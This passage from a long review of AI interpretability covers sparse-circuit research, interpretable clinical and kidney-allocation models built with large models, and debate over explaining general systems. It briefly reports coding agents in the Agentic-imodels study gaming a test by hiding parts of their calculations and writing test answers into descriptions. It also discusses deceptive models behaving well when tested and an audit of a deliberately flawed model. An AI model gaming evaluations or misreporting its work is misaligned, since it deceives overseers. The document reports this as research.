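3. At the end of the text, an attention mechanism in a later layer uses the detector to find the opening mark, and copies the quote type from there to the current position.
4. A positive value raises the score for a closing double mark, and a negative value raises the score for a single one.

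The complete circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections, few enough to follow with pencil and paper. Each node is a unit or a point where a unit reads or writes a signal. The four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so they also do some other work. Gao and colleagues think they do little enough of it that someone could find this circuit without knowing the task in advance.

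A second circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text and closes two if the average is high enough. If the cutoff were 0.15, for example, two open brackets among 10 tokens would give an average of 0.2, and the model would correctly close both. The same two brackets among 40 tokens would give an average of 0.05, and the model would mistakenly close only one.

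The researchers tested this prediction on the full model, which did fail on long lists. Ordinary models of similar ability were vulnerable to long lists too. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment also caused the full model to close two brackets when only one needed closing. These results are strong evidence that the researchers had understood the circuit, because they used it to predict mistakes that the full model then made.

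But the researchers had chosen the three circuits by hand because they looked simple. Each still took a researcher about a day, and the bracket circuit would be hard to find without knowing the task. Its six main components have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and units that the researchers left out of their explanation have another 1,217.

### The price of sparsity

Making a model sparser shrinks its circuits but also makes it less capable. Gao and colleagues partly avoided this trade-off by making the network larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights. The larger network has more possible positions for those weights, and it is both more capable and more interpretable.

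Such models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as ordinary models of comparable ability. This is partly because graphics chips get their speed from multiplying large, full blocks of numbers, and these models' nonzero weights are too scattered to form such blocks. On one widely used chip, the circuits that multiply full blocks are about 16 times as fast as those that can handle scattered numbers.

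The researchers also struggled to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, is on the order of 100,000 times larger. The researchers conclude that nobody will be able to train the most capable models this way. They also accept that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, and cheaper computing would not help with that.

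The researchers suggest two less ambitious uses. One is to build a series of readable models, up to about the level of GPT-3 (a 2020 language model), and look for patterns that recur in larger systems. The other is to train a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between their internal numbers. In a first test, the researchers changed the quote-type signal in a sparse model and translated the change into the ordinary model. This made the ordinary model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar test on another task had a weaker effect. Both tests used models with only four layers.

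### Circuits that the model does not use

A small circuit is useful to an auditor only if the full model computes its answers the same way. Gao and colleagues doubted that their test fully established this. Their circuits did not fully meet a stricter standard, under which replacing a unit outside the circuit with any value it normally takes should not affect performance on the task.

A later replication, using sparse models trained on short stories, showed that the problem can be serious, because the search could find circuits for things the model had never learned to do. The replication also confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits than ordinary models, although the advantage was less consistent on one of the three tasks. The circuits also looked readable.

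The clearest case was a nonsense task, in which the replication searched for a circuit that answers "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The model normally completes a sentence about Leo with "he" and one about Rita with "she", and a circuit of about ten nodes was enough for that. The nonsense pattern is of no use for predicting text, but the search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that produced it with more than 95% accuracy. By choosing which units to disable, the search can create a behaviour that the full model does not have.

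Circuits for sensible tasks could also be misleading. In one circuit, an attention mechanism spread its attention evenly over the whole sentence, whereas in the full model it focuses on the person's name. In others, a unit had a different meaning than it had in the full model.

The replication also tested whether circuits predict what the model will do on new sentences. In "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged ...", the next word should be "him", for Leo. The search for circuits used only sentences about a man and a woman, so a circuit could succeed by using either the first person's gender or the opposite of the second person's. These methods give different answers when both people are of the same gender. On such sentences, the full model chose the right word 81% of the time. The search ran 100 times from different random starting points and produced 77 sufficiently accurate circuits, but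 many of these were almost always wrong on the new sentences. They used the opposite of the second person's gender, so they could not explain the full model's behaviour.

These results are stronger evidence against the search method than against sparse training. The replication also disabled units by setting them to zero instead of to their average values, which usually gave smaller circuits and may have made them less faithful. The replication does not refute the bracket circuit, which had correctly predicted the full model's mistakes. But an auditor should check that a circuit predicts what the full model does in cases the search did not use, as well as that it is small and has a low loss on the original task.

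### Reading single weights

A circuit explains a weight's role in one task, but the same weight may contribute to many others. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026) instead tests whether people can explain weights one at a time. It studies OpenAI's sparse coding model, a matched pair of sparse and ordinary models trained on short stories, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model with about 70 million weights. A weight counts as interpretable only if its explanation passes two complementary checks.

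A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models passed, far more than in the ordinary ones. The paper also counts the zeros as trivially interpretable, since a missing connection needs no explanation. In a model where one weight in a thousand is nonzero, at least 99.9% of the weights therefore count as interpretable, even if people can't explain any of the nonzero ones. The share of nonzero weights that people can explain is more informative than the overall share.

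If the result holds up, it avoids one weakness of circuits, because nobody has to choose a task before explaining a weight. But even an auditor who understood every connection in the bracket circuit could not predict that a long list would fool the model without also understanding how the connections work together. In a sparse model with tens of millions of nonzero weights, the auditor would still have to work out most of these interactions.

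## Using large models to build or back up small ones

Interpreting a language model takes a lot of resources and still leaves most of it opaque. A hospital or bank may not need to try, because it can use a large model for part of the work and leave the decision to an interpretable one. The large model can help design the small one, guide a simple formula for each new case, or handle only the cases that simple rules leave undecided.

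### Letting a black box suggest the terms

Doctors often predict the time until an event with a Cox model, a regression in which each input multiplies the rate of the event by a fixed factor. If frailty multiplies the rate of falls by 1.5 and a past stroke multiplies it by 1.2, a frail patient who has had a stroke falls at 1.8 times the rate of a patient with neither condition. The model's builder must decide which inputs to include, which need a curve, and which pairs interact. With 59 inputs, there are 1,711 possible pairs.

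Yan (2026) used a black box to guide these choices in a study of falls and related injuries. The data covered 220,341 patients aged 50 or over in Lothian, Scotland, of whom 8,489 had such an injury within a year. The black box was a random survival forest, which averages many decision trees. A program used SHAP to measure how the forest relied on each input, and turned the results into suggestions for a Cox model. The program suggested dropping 15 inputs, fitting curves for four others, including age and frailty, and letting the effect of age depend on four conditions or treatments, such as osteoporosis. Yan then repeated this with all 409 available inputs.

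| Cox model | Inputs offered | Parameters | Concordance | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without suggestions | 59 | 73 | 0.715 | 0.961 |
| With suggestions | 59 | 70 | 0.719 | 0.962 |
| Without suggestions | 409 | 423 | 0.713 | 0.846 |
| With suggestions | 409 | 129 | 0.722 | 0.952 |

Concordance, the equivalent of AUC for the time until an event, is the chance that, of two comparable patients, the one who fell sooner had the higher predicted risk. With 59 inputs, the suggestions put only about four more pairs in every 1,000 in the right order. They helped more with 409 inputs, where they removed over two-thirds of the parameters and most of the overfitting. A penalty on large weights, the standard remedy for overfitting, might have achieved some of this without a black box. Yan validated the falls model only internally, on patients from the same records.

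SHAP's weaknesses matter less here than in an audit. If SHAP misdescribes the forest, the Cox model is built using a poor suggestion and may perform worse on held-out patients. But doctors don't rely on SHAP to explain a patient's risk, because they can read the Cox model itself.

A tabular foundation model can play the same role for an additive model. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026) hid different combinations of inputs from TabPFN and looked for groups whose joint effect differed from the sum of their separate effects. They added the most frequent groups to an EBM as extra terms, which usually improved it more than the terms its own search found. On one collection of datasets with numerical outcomes, the improved EBM had an average rank of 2.4 among six models, ahead of boosted trees at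 3.3 but behind TabPFN at 1.6. Some of the new terms can combine three inputs, so the EBM may become harder to read as it becomes more accurate.

### Language models that supply features or write rules

Text is difficult for additive models because most phrases are rare. In one set of financial news sentences, 91% of the three-word phrases appeared only once in the training data, too rarely for a model to learn a reliable weight for each. *Augmenting Interpretable Models with LLMs during Training* (Singh, Askari and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to convert each phrase into a list of numbers, so that phrases with similar meanings get similar lists. A regression on these lists gives every phrase a single weight, even if the phrase wasn't in the training data. The program then stores the weights in a dictionary and no longer needs the language model. To classify a film review, it looks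 up the phrases and adds their weights.

On four datasets, this model was right 82% to 93% of the time. It beat an ordinary count of phrases by 0.5 to 8 percentage points but trailed the best black-box model by 4 to 6. Anyone can inspect the weights, although the dictionary may contain over 100,000 of them.

Language models can also write the whole interpretable model. Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026), in *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, describe a program called CLIPPER, which works as follows:

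1. It shows a language model up to 100 training cases and asks for one rule, written as computer code.
2. It tests the rule on all the training cases and gives it a weight, which is larger if the rule picks out positive cases more cleanly.
3. It increases the importance of the cases that the rules so far get wrong, then asks for another rule.

The finished model adds up the weights of the rules that apply to a case and predicts "yes" if the total outweighs a fixed starting value. It typically has 5 to 14 rules and runs without the language model. The table compares its average error on seven tabular datasets with that of an older program, which builds rules in the same cycle but finds each one by a statistical search.

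| Training cases | 100 | 250 | 600 | 1,200 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules from a language model | 24.8% | 23.2% | 22.8% | 22.4% | 22.2% |
| Rules from a statistical search | 26.2% | 23.9% | 22.4% | 22.0% | 21.3% |

The language model did better when data were scarce, probably because its training had covered something about the subject. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the names of the columns and categories with meaningless codes, the error with 250 cases rose by 1.1 points. The codes would also stop a language model from recognising a well-known public dataset, so memorisation could account for part of that rise. On a set of texts whose labels appeared after the model's training ended, CLIPPER had an error of 6.9%, compared with 8.4% for the search, and memorisation cannot explain that result.

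In *Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent built a model to predict which children with a head injury had a brain injury, so that fewer would need a CT scan. The agent proposed yes-or-no questions that a language model could answer from the medical notes, and kept the five that worked best in a weighted sum. Over four rounds, a team that included an emergency doctor checked each version of the model and changed the agent's instructions.

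The first version had an AUC of 0.92, but one of its questions was whether the child had a brain bleed, which doctors usually learn only from a scan. The team found that many of the children had come from other hospitals with a diagnosis, and removed those children from the data. The third version had an AUC of 0.93 at one hospital site but only 0.71 at another, which had supplied a quarter of the patients. Giving the sites equal weight raised the AUC at the second site to 0.80. The final model had an overall AUC of 0.91, compared with 0.75 for PECARN, the rule doctors use most often. PECARN's designers wanted above all to avoid missing injuries, but the new model also did better when the researchers required both to catch the same share of injuries.

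The language model's reading of the notes is still opaque, though a doctor could answer the five questions instead. From the third round, the agent also had to reject any question whose effect was opposite to the direction the language model predicted. That rule could have kept the misleading asthma term out of the pneumonia model, but it would also reject a surprising effect that was real.

### Printed formulas that leave something out

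An AI agent asked to produce a readable model may produce one that only looks readable. In *Agentic-imodels*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) had coding agents invent new kinds of model for tabular data. The researchers scored each model on accuracy and on whether a language model could answer questions about its predictions from a printed description. The descriptions of at least four of the ten models they highlight omit part of the calculation.

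One of these, HingeEBM, prints a weighted sum, but its predictions can also include corrections from an EBM that it does not print. In a test on artificial data, the true effect of one input was 1.5 per unit above zero and 0.3 per unit below it. The printed formula gave 1.54 everywhere, so for a value of −2 it showed a contribution of −3.1 when the true one was −0.6. The formula looks like the model but is a post-hoc explanation, with the weaknesses that Rudin objects to.

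Some agents even wrote answers to the test questions into the descriptions. The researchers detected this because scores fell on new questions. A user can detect a hidden correction by calculating a few predictions from the printed formula and comparing them with the program's output. It is safer still to use only the printed formula and measure its accuracy.

### Fitting a formula to each new case

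In the second arrangement, a tabular foundation model reads a table of past cases, and a simple formula computes the prediction from the model's internal numbers. In *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026) predict with a weighted average of past outcomes, as in TabPFN-3's last step, giving the most weight to the cases that the network places closest to the new one.

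On 55 datasets, this method was right 82.9% of the time, compared with 83.1% for a single run of the original network. But its weights were spread about as widely as if it had averaged 29% of the past cases equally. With a table of 1,000 patients, a doctor would have to look at about 290 patients to see where a prediction came from. Using only the five closest cases solves that problem but lowers accuracy to 81.3%.

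Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, produce a weighted sum of the inputs instead:

1. A foundation model, TabICLv2, predicts the outcome for every past case without seeing that case's own outcome.
2. A regression fits one weighted sum to these predictions across the whole table.
3. For a new case, the program finds the 400 past cases most similar to it, according to the network's internal numbers.
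4. A second regression fits the errors that the first sum makes on those 400 cases, counting the most similar ones most heavily.
5. The program adds the two sums together and uses the result to make the prediction.

Take the earlier example in which the risk of falling is 50% for confused patients on sleeping pills and 10% for everyone else. Suppose that TabICLv2 has learned this exactly and that a patient's neighbours all share their state of confusion. Ignoring the penalty that keeps the weights small, the method gives these formulas, in percentage points:

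| | Starting value | If confused | If on sleeping pills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared formula | 6 | +20 | +8 |
| Final formula for a confused patient | −10 | +20 | +40 |
| Final formula for a patient who is not confused | 10 | +20 | 0 |

The final formulas give the right risk for every patient, which the shared formula cannot do. For a confused patient on pills, the sum is −10 + 20 + 40, or 50%. If the confusion cleared up, the risk would fall by 40 points, to 10%, rather than by the 20 points the formula implies, because the patient would have different neighbours and therefore a different formula. Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge this limit. The weights do not show how an input affected the choice of neighbours or the fitting of the formula, so even an input with a weight of zero can influence the prediction.

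The accuracy cost is modest. The researchers ran 386 tests on datasets from four benchmark collections, with at most 1,600 training cases each. These are the average accuracies:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| TabICLv2 | 84.5% |
| Local weighted sums | 83.4% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 82.1% |
| EBM | 81.0% |
| Logistic regression | 76.0% |

Here the local sums were more accurate than an EBM, but an EBM is a single model that an auditor needs to read only once. The local method can produce a different formula for each of 10,000 patients, and it needs the foundation model every time. The network that selects the neighbours remains opaque. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026), a study of a similar network's internal numbers, calls understanding of how these models compute their predictions "very limited".

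### Letting rules decide the clear cases

The third arrangement gives the large model only the difficult cases. In an early test, Singh, Askari and colleagues used their dictionary of phrases to classify the half of the texts for which its confidence scores were highest, and passed the rest to a black box. Average accuracy was only about half a percentage point lower than when the black box classified every text.

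*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (Pollack, Daillak and colleagues, October 2026) applied the idea to kidney transplants. Nearly 30% of the kidneys that US teams recovered from deceased donors in 2023 were never transplanted. The organisations that place kidneys must offer each one to patients in order of priority, and the kidney deteriorates in the meantime. They can depart from this order for a kidney that is hard to place, but that is unfair to the patients they pass over.

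The researchers predicted the chance $p$ that a patient would accept a kidney within the first 100 offers. They set the penalty for keeping a hard-to-place kidney in the queue at 1, and the penalty for skipping the queue unnecessarily at 0.5. Keeping a kidney in the queue therefore has an expected penalty of $1-p$, and skipping it has an expected penalty of $0.5p$. The two are equal when $p$ is 2/3, so keeping the kidney in the queue is better when $p$ is higher.

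Two interpretable models, a decision tree and a set of 80 rules taken from a random forest, then estimate $p$. Each also gives a plausible range for $p$ and recommends an action only if the whole range lies on one side of 2/3. For one group of good-quality kidneys, the tree's range is 92% to 94%, so it recommends the queue. For another, the range is 49% to 71%, so it makes no recommendation. If neither model recommends anything, or they disagree, the case goes to an expert. In the study, XGBoost, a boosted-tree program, stood in for the expert.

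The rules settled 93.5% of the 21,574 test kidneys, and XGBoost decided the other 6.5%. The average cost was 9.1% higher than if XGBoost had decided every case.

| Who decided | Share of kidneys | Accuracy of the rules | Accuracy of XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both rule models, in agreement | 79.4% | 84.9% | 85.3% |
| The decision tree alone | 7.8% | 56.5% | 65.8% |
| The forest's rules alone | 6.4% | 60.6% | 65.3% |
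| Passed on to XGBoost | 6.5% | – | 70.4% |

When the two rule models agreed, they did almost as well as the black box. About two-thirds of the extra cost came from the 14.2% of kidneys for which only one of them made a recommendation. The costs partly explain the low accuracy in those rows. If a kidney has a 55% chance of early acceptance, skipping the queue has the lower expected cost, but it will turn out to be unnecessary more often than not. A recommendation therefore means that the better action is clear, even when the outcome is uncertain.

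### Why the cases passed on need scrutiny

Overall figures like 93.5% can make such a system seem more transparent than it is in the cases where transparency matters most. The rules mostly settle cases that any reasonable model would get right. The kidneys they left undecided were more often of middling quality, and XGBoost was right about only 70% of them, compared with 85% of those on which the rule models agreed. If a black box decides these cases, people cannot follow its reasoning where it is more likely to be wrong.

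An auditor also has less to work with in XGBoost. Pollack and colleagues asked an AI agent to compare the 113 rules behind the recommendations with medical research. The agent suggested keeping 62, referring 43 to doctors and reversing eight. One of the eight skips the queue for some otherwise good kidneys because a blood test suggests that the donor's kidneys were injured. Recent studies suggest that such kidneys can do well after a transplant, so the rule may reflect excessive caution in past decisions. Doctors have not confirmed the agent's suggestions, but they could check 113 rules. XGBoost may have learned the same caution, but it has no comparable list to check.

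The way a system learns which cases to pass on can make the problem worse. Heile, Seltzer and colleagues (2026), in *Multistage Defer Trees for Hybrid Interpretability*, train small decision trees that pass a case to a black box when the black box seems to do better. Suppose a black box gets 50 training cases right because it has memorised them, while a small tree gets 35 of them right. The system will learn to pass similar cases to the black box, although it may do no better than the tree on new ones. The researchers found that a black box's error on the cases passed to it could be more than ten times the tree's error on the rest.

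They reduce this risk by also training the black box on the other cases, giving less weight to those least like the ones passed on. They also use several small trees in sequence, so that fewer cases reach the black box. The last model can be an EBM instead of a black box. The kidney system is less exposed to this risk because it passes cases on when the rules are uncertain or disagree, without comparing them with XGBoost.

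Sending the difficult cases to people would avoid relying on a black box, but the kidney study did not test how well experts would decide them. Its results also suggest that experts should review the kidneys for which only one rule model made a recommendation, because XGBoost was even less accurate on those than on the 6.5%. Reviewing both groups would mean checking about a fifth of all kidneys.

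## Arguments for and against extending interpretable methods to general systems

Cynthia Rudin wants interpretable models for high-stakes decisions, but in August 2026 she told AIhub that researchers "currently have no idea" how to build an interpretable language model, because they don't know what interpretability means for such a system. In an undated interview, Gulan's *Opening the Black Box*, she said that researchers had already built large interpretable models and knew how to interpret networks for images and time series, so size alone is not the obstacle. She compared ChatGPT to a smoothie, because nobody can tell where any piece of information went.

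Work on interpretable image models started with a definition of what counts as an explanation. Rudin observed in 2019 that experts explain what they see by pointing to parts of a picture, so her group built a network that compares a bird's head, throat and feathers with those in its training photographs and adds up the similarities. Nobody has a comparable account of what would explain a paragraph of text, and a translation, a legal argument and a piece of code might each need a different one.

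### Whether readability must cost accuracy

One argument for extending interpretable methods to general systems is that many researchers overestimated how much accuracy these methods lose on tabular data. In 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, published a chart showing accuracy falling as models became easier to explain. Rudin points out that the chart's axes had no scale and that it was not based on data. When researchers compared models on real tables, the gap in accuracy was often small, which is a reason to measure the gap in language models before assuming it is large. Adebayo (2024) goes further in *Interpretable Intelligence*, presenting Steerling-8B as proof that large interpretable models need not sacrifice performance. He is the chief executive of Guide Labs, which released the model, and he updated the essay after the release.

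The reply is that readable models do well on tabular data for reasons that don't apply to text. Rudin herself attributes their success on loan, crime and health data to noise in the data, and the theorems behind that explanation give no reason to expect a readable substitute for a language model.

Interpretable models may also match black boxes on data with little noise. Image labels contain little noise, yet Rudin reports that her bird-recognition design was about as accurate as the networks it came from. The mammogram model AsymMirai, however, was clearly less accurate than the black box it came from. In language, Steerling scored about 10% below comparable models, and weight-sparse transformers needed at least 100 times as much computing as ordinary ones. Readability has so far tended to reduce accuracy or require more computing, but these are early attempts and don't show how small those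 drawbacks could become.

Rudin has proposed that organisations introducing a black-box model should have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. A hospital could run that comparison on a laptop. The developer of a language model would have to train a second model of similar size, which could double its training costs, or train pairs of small models and extrapolate from the results.

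### Whether the cost stays fixed

The weights added by an interpretable layer might become unimportant as models grow. Steerling's concept layer makes up about 4% of the model's 8 billion weights, or 320 million. If a developer used the same list of concepts in a model with 800 billion weights, the layer might have to grow because each concept would need a longer list of numbers. Even if it became ten times larger, it would be only 0.4% of the model.

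This works only if the same list is still good enough as the model learns more. Amodei writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet and that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. Steerling's 33,000 named concepts are about a thousandth of 30 million, although its concepts and Anthropic's features are different kinds of units. If the list stayed the same while the model learned more, a growing share of the model's knowledge would have to go into unnamed concepts or the residual. The model might remain accurate but become less readable. If the list grew with the model, the resources it requires would no longer be fixed.

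Other constraints multiply the cost of training. A developer could easily afford a 0.4% increase, but a hundredfold increase would turn a $10 million training run into a $1 billion one.

### Keeping general systems out of narrow decisions

A more modest proposal avoids the problem. Interpretable models often do well on narrow decisions, such as whether to grant a loan, so a general system need not make them. It could still do other parts of the work:

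1. A language model reads an applicant's payslips and records their income.
2. A clerk compares the figure with the payslips.
3. An additive model calculates the risk of default.
4. A language model drafts the letter to the applicant.

If the language model misreads £4,000 as £40,000, the clerk can catch the mistake without knowing why it happened.

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, applies a similar idea to AI as a whole. He describes general intelligence as a collection of services that perform particular tasks, including developing new services. He argues that people can control such a system even if its components are opaque, partly by restricting the information and resources each one receives. For example, a translation service that never receives a hospital's patient records cannot reveal them. His later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* still holds that structured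 workflows can steer even superintelligent capabilities, without autonomous agents with their own agendas.

Drexler calls this "functional transparency". People know what a component can do, but not how it reaches an answer, so this is not transparency in any of Lipton's three senses. It works best when people can check what passes between the components. A clerk can check one income figure, but an AI system that spends a week writing software may produce thousands of pages of intermediate work.

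Dividing a task among services can also make errors more common. If ten services each make a mistake in 1% of cases, independently, about 10% of cases will contain at least one mistake. The records should still help people identify which service made it.

Developers may also prefer a single system. Drexler expected specialised services to come from specialised systems, but he later acknowledged that one language model can translate, summarise and write code. This weakened his argument that a single general system would be harder to build, though he noted that developers still adapt such models to particular tasks. This doesn't affect the case for using a readable model to score loans, but it leaves open what to do about tasks without fixed inputs, which are the main reason for building general systems.

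### Systems too knowledgeable for a short description

The most basic objection is that a system with vast knowledge may have no description short enough for a person to understand. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay for AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) point out that the weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, and they doubt that anyone could reduce its behaviour to a paragraph, or about a kilobyte. If someone could, they argue, a much smaller model might have been enough.

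Suppose a system stores the answers to a million unrelated yes-or-no questions, such as whether each of a million bridges charges a toll. A one-kilobyte description has room for only 8,000 of those answers. Rewording it can't make the rest fit, because none of the answers follows from the others.

However, it might be possible to explain briefly how the system uses its knowledge, just as a librarian can explain how a catalogue works without reciting every book. Rudin also notes that a set of logical rules can be very large even though the explanation of each prediction is short. A person might therefore be able to check any answer about a bridge by looking up one entry, without reading the whole list.

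This reply assumes that the system stores its facts separately from the procedures that use them, as a library does, but training a neural network does not require that separation. Hendrycks and Hiscott add that much of a model's complexity deals with unusual cases that no simple rule covers. A short description would leave out these cases, which are often the dangerous ones. If a system answers a billion requests a day and a description correctly predicts its behaviour 99.9% of the time, the description would still be wrong about a million requests a day.

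### Readable parts and the time needed to read them

Another objection is that people could understand every part of a system without understanding the whole. Even reading the parts takes a long time. The table assumes one minute per item and a 2,000-hour working year.

| What a person reads | Items | Hours | Working years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling's named concepts | 33,000 | 550 | 0.3 |
| Its named and unnamed concepts | 133,000 | 2,217 | 1.1 |
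| Features found in Claude 3 Sonnet | 30 million | 500,000 | 250 |
| Every pair of Steerling's named concepts | 544 million | 9.1 million | 4,500 |

One person could read Steerling's named concepts in about 14 weeks. Pairs of concepts also matter, because a model may treat two ideas together differently from how it treats each one alone. Steerling's last step only adds up its concepts, but the transformer before it can combine information in far more complex ways. Many pairs will rarely or never occur, but auditors don't know in advance which ones they can ignore. Checking groups of three or more would take far longer than checking pairs.

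In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook argue that the divide-and-conquer strategy of current research on explanations does not show how a trained system works as a whole, which people need to know to judge whether it is safe. They propose borrowing methods from the life sciences, where researchers coordinate different ways of discovering how an organism's parts work together.

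With a hierarchy, an auditor could read summaries of groups instead of individual concepts. If Steerling's named concepts formed 182 groups of about 182 each, reading one summary per group would take three hours, and considering every pair of groups would take about 275 hours. The auditor could then open only the groups that looked suspicious. Programmers understand large programs in a similar way, by learning what each module does without reading all of its code. But they design modules to have few connections, while a network may have important connections between any two groups. Summaries of "medicine" and "law" might not reveal a strange response to one drug in one kind of lawsuit.

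Anthropic already uses AI to label features, and a program can read 30 million of them, but the labels still need checking. If 1% of the labels for Steerling's named concepts were wrong, 330 concepts would have misleading names. An auditor could check a random sample of 300 labels in five hours, but even if all 300 were right, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 1%.

A label can also be right for one set of texts and wrong for another. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe a 2021 study in which a unit in the language model BERT seemed to respond to a clear pattern, but the pattern disappeared when researchers used a different collection of sentences. Automated reading therefore requires varied tests and a reader that does not make the same mistakes as the people or programs checking it.

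An auditor checking whether a model deceives its users may not need to understand how it writes poetry. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the change of direction at Google DeepMind, Neel Nanda recommends judging interpretability methods by how well they do on measurable tasks related to safety problems in today's models. This approach doesn't require understanding the whole model, but it assumes that researchers know which problems to look for and can find the parts responsible. They could miss a dangerous behaviour they didn't anticipate if it depends on parts they haven't examined.

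### What a named concept can hide

Even a short list of correctly named concepts can mislead because of leakage, the problem that Guide Labs acknowledged in Steerling. For example, a model that rates a concept called "high income" from 0 to 1 might learn to give men strengths such as 0.90 and women strengths such as 0.91. A person would read both as "high income", but later calculations could use the difference to treat men and women differently. If the model records strengths to two decimal places, one concept can take 101 different values, although its name suggests only a rough scale from low to high.

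Rounding every strength to 0 or 1 would remove that signal, but it would also discard legitimate differences, such as between a high income and a very high one. The pattern of active concepts could still carry hidden information. Auditors can test for this by training a second model to predict a person's sex from the concept strengths alone. If it succeeds, the strengths contain that information, although the original model may not use it. If it fails, that is only weak evidence that the information is absent, because a better model might succeed. Auditors can also only test for information they think to look for.

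### Competition and the cost of readability

If readable systems still cost more to build after researchers solved these problems, a company that built one might lose customers to a competitor that didn't. Rudin told AIhub that interpretable models are already harder to sell, and that companies use black boxes to conceal proprietary technology. A hospital, for example, has little reason to keep paying for a formula it can copy onto a card.

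Competition could also favour interpretability. Amodei writes that Anthropic plans to use interpretability commercially, especially in industries where customers value explanations. He also thinks the United States and its allies could use a lead over China to spend more time on interpretability before building the most powerful systems, and he supports export controls on chips to preserve that lead. He thinks even a one- or two-year lead could be decisive. His argument for using the lead this way assumes that the leading companies would slow down rather than use the extra time to get further ahead.

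Governments could instead adopt a rule, suggested by Rudin, that nobody may use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The rule could stop a bank from using a language model to score loans. It would not restrict general use of the language model, because no interpretable model is equally capable across its full range of tasks. The rule could even weaken the incentive to develop one, since a company that succeeded could no longer use its own black box for those high-stakes decisions.

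### Whether full understanding is the right aim

Hendrycks and Hiscott think the field should put fewer resources into explaining large networks piece by piece, though they don't ask researchers to stop. Meteorologists predict the weather without following each molecule, and psychologists explain decisions without listing the contribution of every neuron. In their view, AI models are complex systems of the same kind, so researchers should begin with patterns across many units and work downwards. They recommend representation engineering, which finds such patterns for properties like honesty and strengthens or weakens them. Hendrycks helped develop this approach.

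Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to interpretability's disappointing record and conclude that its returns have been "roughly nonexistent". In one case they cite, researchers at DeepMind spent months studying how Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights, performed a single task. The units the researchers identified did less well when the format of the task changed slightly. In another case, sparse autoencoders were worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests.

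That claim, made in May 2025, now looks too strong. The bracket circuit OpenAI published that November correctly predicted mistakes that the full model made, although the model was tiny. Interpretability tools have also helped Anthropic examine its models before release. But the weather analogy raises a difficulty for representation engineering too. A forecast can be useful if it is usually right, but a safety check may need to detect one rare kind of deception, which may not show up in patterns that describe a model's usual behaviour.

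In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend the detailed approach. They hypothesize that neural networks contain implicit explanations, which researchers can extract and understand. If so, studying a large network's mechanisms can reveal real structure rather than just a mass of weak connections. However, a network might contain such explanations for some tasks but not for others.

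In 2025, Amodei argued that interpretability research was urgent because AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. Behavioural tests might not expose a deceptive system, because it could behave well while being tested. He therefore wanted researchers to study the inner workings of these systems, and described a "race between interpretability and model intelligence".

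Anthropic has tried a version of this. One team secretly gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes in its tasks, and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. The experiment shows that the tools can help in an audit, but not that they would find a flaw in a more capable model that was trying to hide it.

Amodei wanted interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027, a more limited goal than full understanding. He expected a true "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that a real MRI shows which areas of the brain are active but does not trace thoughts neuron by neuron, so the comparison supports their approach as much as his.

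### Tested reliability instead of explanation

Some philosophers question whether people need to understand a system at all. Alex John London argues that doctors already rely on treatments they cannot explain. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and nobody is certain why lithium stabilises mood. Doctors had good reason to use these drugs because they worked. Doctors have also given harmful treatments because the theory behind them seemed plausible. London concludes that careful testing matters more than explanation, and that a general preference for simple but less accurate models is a "lethal prejudice".

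London also disputes the usual lesson of the pneumonia model. Patients with asthma did have a lower risk of death under normal care, so the model's predictions were right for patients who received that care. The mistake would have been to use it to judge who would be safe without that care. Being able to read the model might even encourage such mistakes, if people take its associations for causes. London would therefore approve each model only for the tasks on which researchers have tested it, much as regulators approve a drug for particular illnesses. In the pneumonia case, though, people discovered the problem by reading a rule, and testing the model on held-out patients would not have revealed it.

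Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, reply that an accurate prediction helps a patient only if someone uses it well. Doctors may reject a black box after seeing it make a small mistake, even if following it would produce better results overall. A less accurate model that they understood could then save more lives. Suppose doctors alone are right 80% of the time. If they follow a model that is 90% accurate in only half of cases, they get the right answer in 85% of cases overall. If they follow a model that is 87% accurate in every case, they get the right answer in 87%.

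This argument depends on people using a model better when they can read it. In the experiments on flat prices and bicycle rentals, seeing how a model worked had little benefit and sometimes made people worse at correcting its mistakes. Grote's position in *The Allure of Simplicity* allows for either result, because it treats opacity in medical models as a problem to the extent that it makes them less likely to work on new patients or makes doctors worse at using them. Researchers can test both effects.

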